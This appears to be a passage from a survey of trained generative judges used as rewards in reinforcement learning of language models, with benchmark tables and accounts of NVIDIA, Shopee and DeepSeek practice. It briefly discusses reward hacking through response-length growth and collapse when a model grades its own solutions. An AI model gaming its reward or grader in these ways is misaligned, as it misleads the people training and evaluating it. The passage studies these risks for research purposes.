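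Lai and colleagues trained policies with several judges and found that a judge's verdict accuracy correlated only weakly with the average scores of the policies trained with it (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark). The share of verdicts that were correct and had matching reasons correlated much more strongly, at 0.92 to 0.96. However, these correlations are based on only a handful of judges, two of which had been trained specifically to give matching reasons.

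EnGRICH provides some evidence of a gain on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow precise instructions such as a word limit. Li and colleagues used their Gemma-3-12B judges to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps. Language models grade the other two benchmarks in the evaluation.

| Judge used as the reward | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
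| None (starting policy) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| GRPO on verdicts | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| GRPO with rationale consistency | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

Only EnGRICH raised the IFEval score above its starting point, by 2.2 points, or 12 of the benchmark's 541 prompts. The run lasted 100 steps, which is short compared with the 700 or more that Liu and colleagues' policies needed before their scores rose rapidly. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports better policies from a judge whose training supervised its verdict on each criterion as well as its final choice.

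In the experiments with general instructions by Liu, Lai, Li and their colleagues, the judges that did best had all learned from the reference judge's reasoning, explanations by Gemini 3 Pro, or points from human critiques, and not only from verdicts or scores. As with CLoud, some of the benefit may come from the extra knowledge in those texts. People did not compare the finished policies in these experiments or in the one with story judges, so it is unconfirmed whether readers would see a gain in quality.

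### Generative judges in developers' own training

Several developers now use trained generative judges to train their own models. NVIDIA used one for a model released in December 2025. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the policy's responses quickly grew longer during this training. Most of the growth was in the policy's private reasoning, which the judge doesn't see, so NVIDIA does not count it as reward hacking. NVIDIA added a bonus for responses that are short compared with others to the same prompt, and a further bonus for the shortest response if its quality score is high enough.

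In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA follows the earlier model's recipe and uses a judge built from Qwen3-235B and trained with the HelpSteer3 framework. The judge reads two answers, writes about the strengths and weaknesses of each, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. To make the reward more reliable, NVIDIA has the judge compare every pair of the policy's answers to a prompt, despite the extra compute this takes.

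The online retailer Shopee uses a smaller judge, an 8B model that compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and decides whether it is better, equal or worse (*Each Prompt Matters*, 2025). The policy earns 1 for a better or equal answer and 0 for a worse one. Shopee reports that the judge clearly outperformed a baseline on the company's own test set, which measures the judge's accuracy but not its effect on the policy.

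*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest by using the policy itself as the judge. For tasks that a program cannot check, it replaces scalar reward models with a generative judge that works from rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains the same model both to answer and to evaluate answers. DeepSeek says this makes the scoring highly robust and requires few human annotations, but gives no measurements when describing the method.

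NVIDIA also does not report a comparison between the resulting policy and one trained with a scalar or direct-verdict judge. These reports therefore show that generative judges are practical at a large scale, but not how much the written reasoning improves the final model.

In DeepSeek's design, the judge keeps learning as the policy changes, which could reduce the problem of unfamiliar answers. But a model that judges its own work may miss the mistakes it tends to make. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the collapse occurred when a model evaluated its own solutions, and a small number of known answers was enough to prevent it. DeepSeek's human annotations might have a similar effect, but a test would have to vary their number and follow the policy through a long training run.
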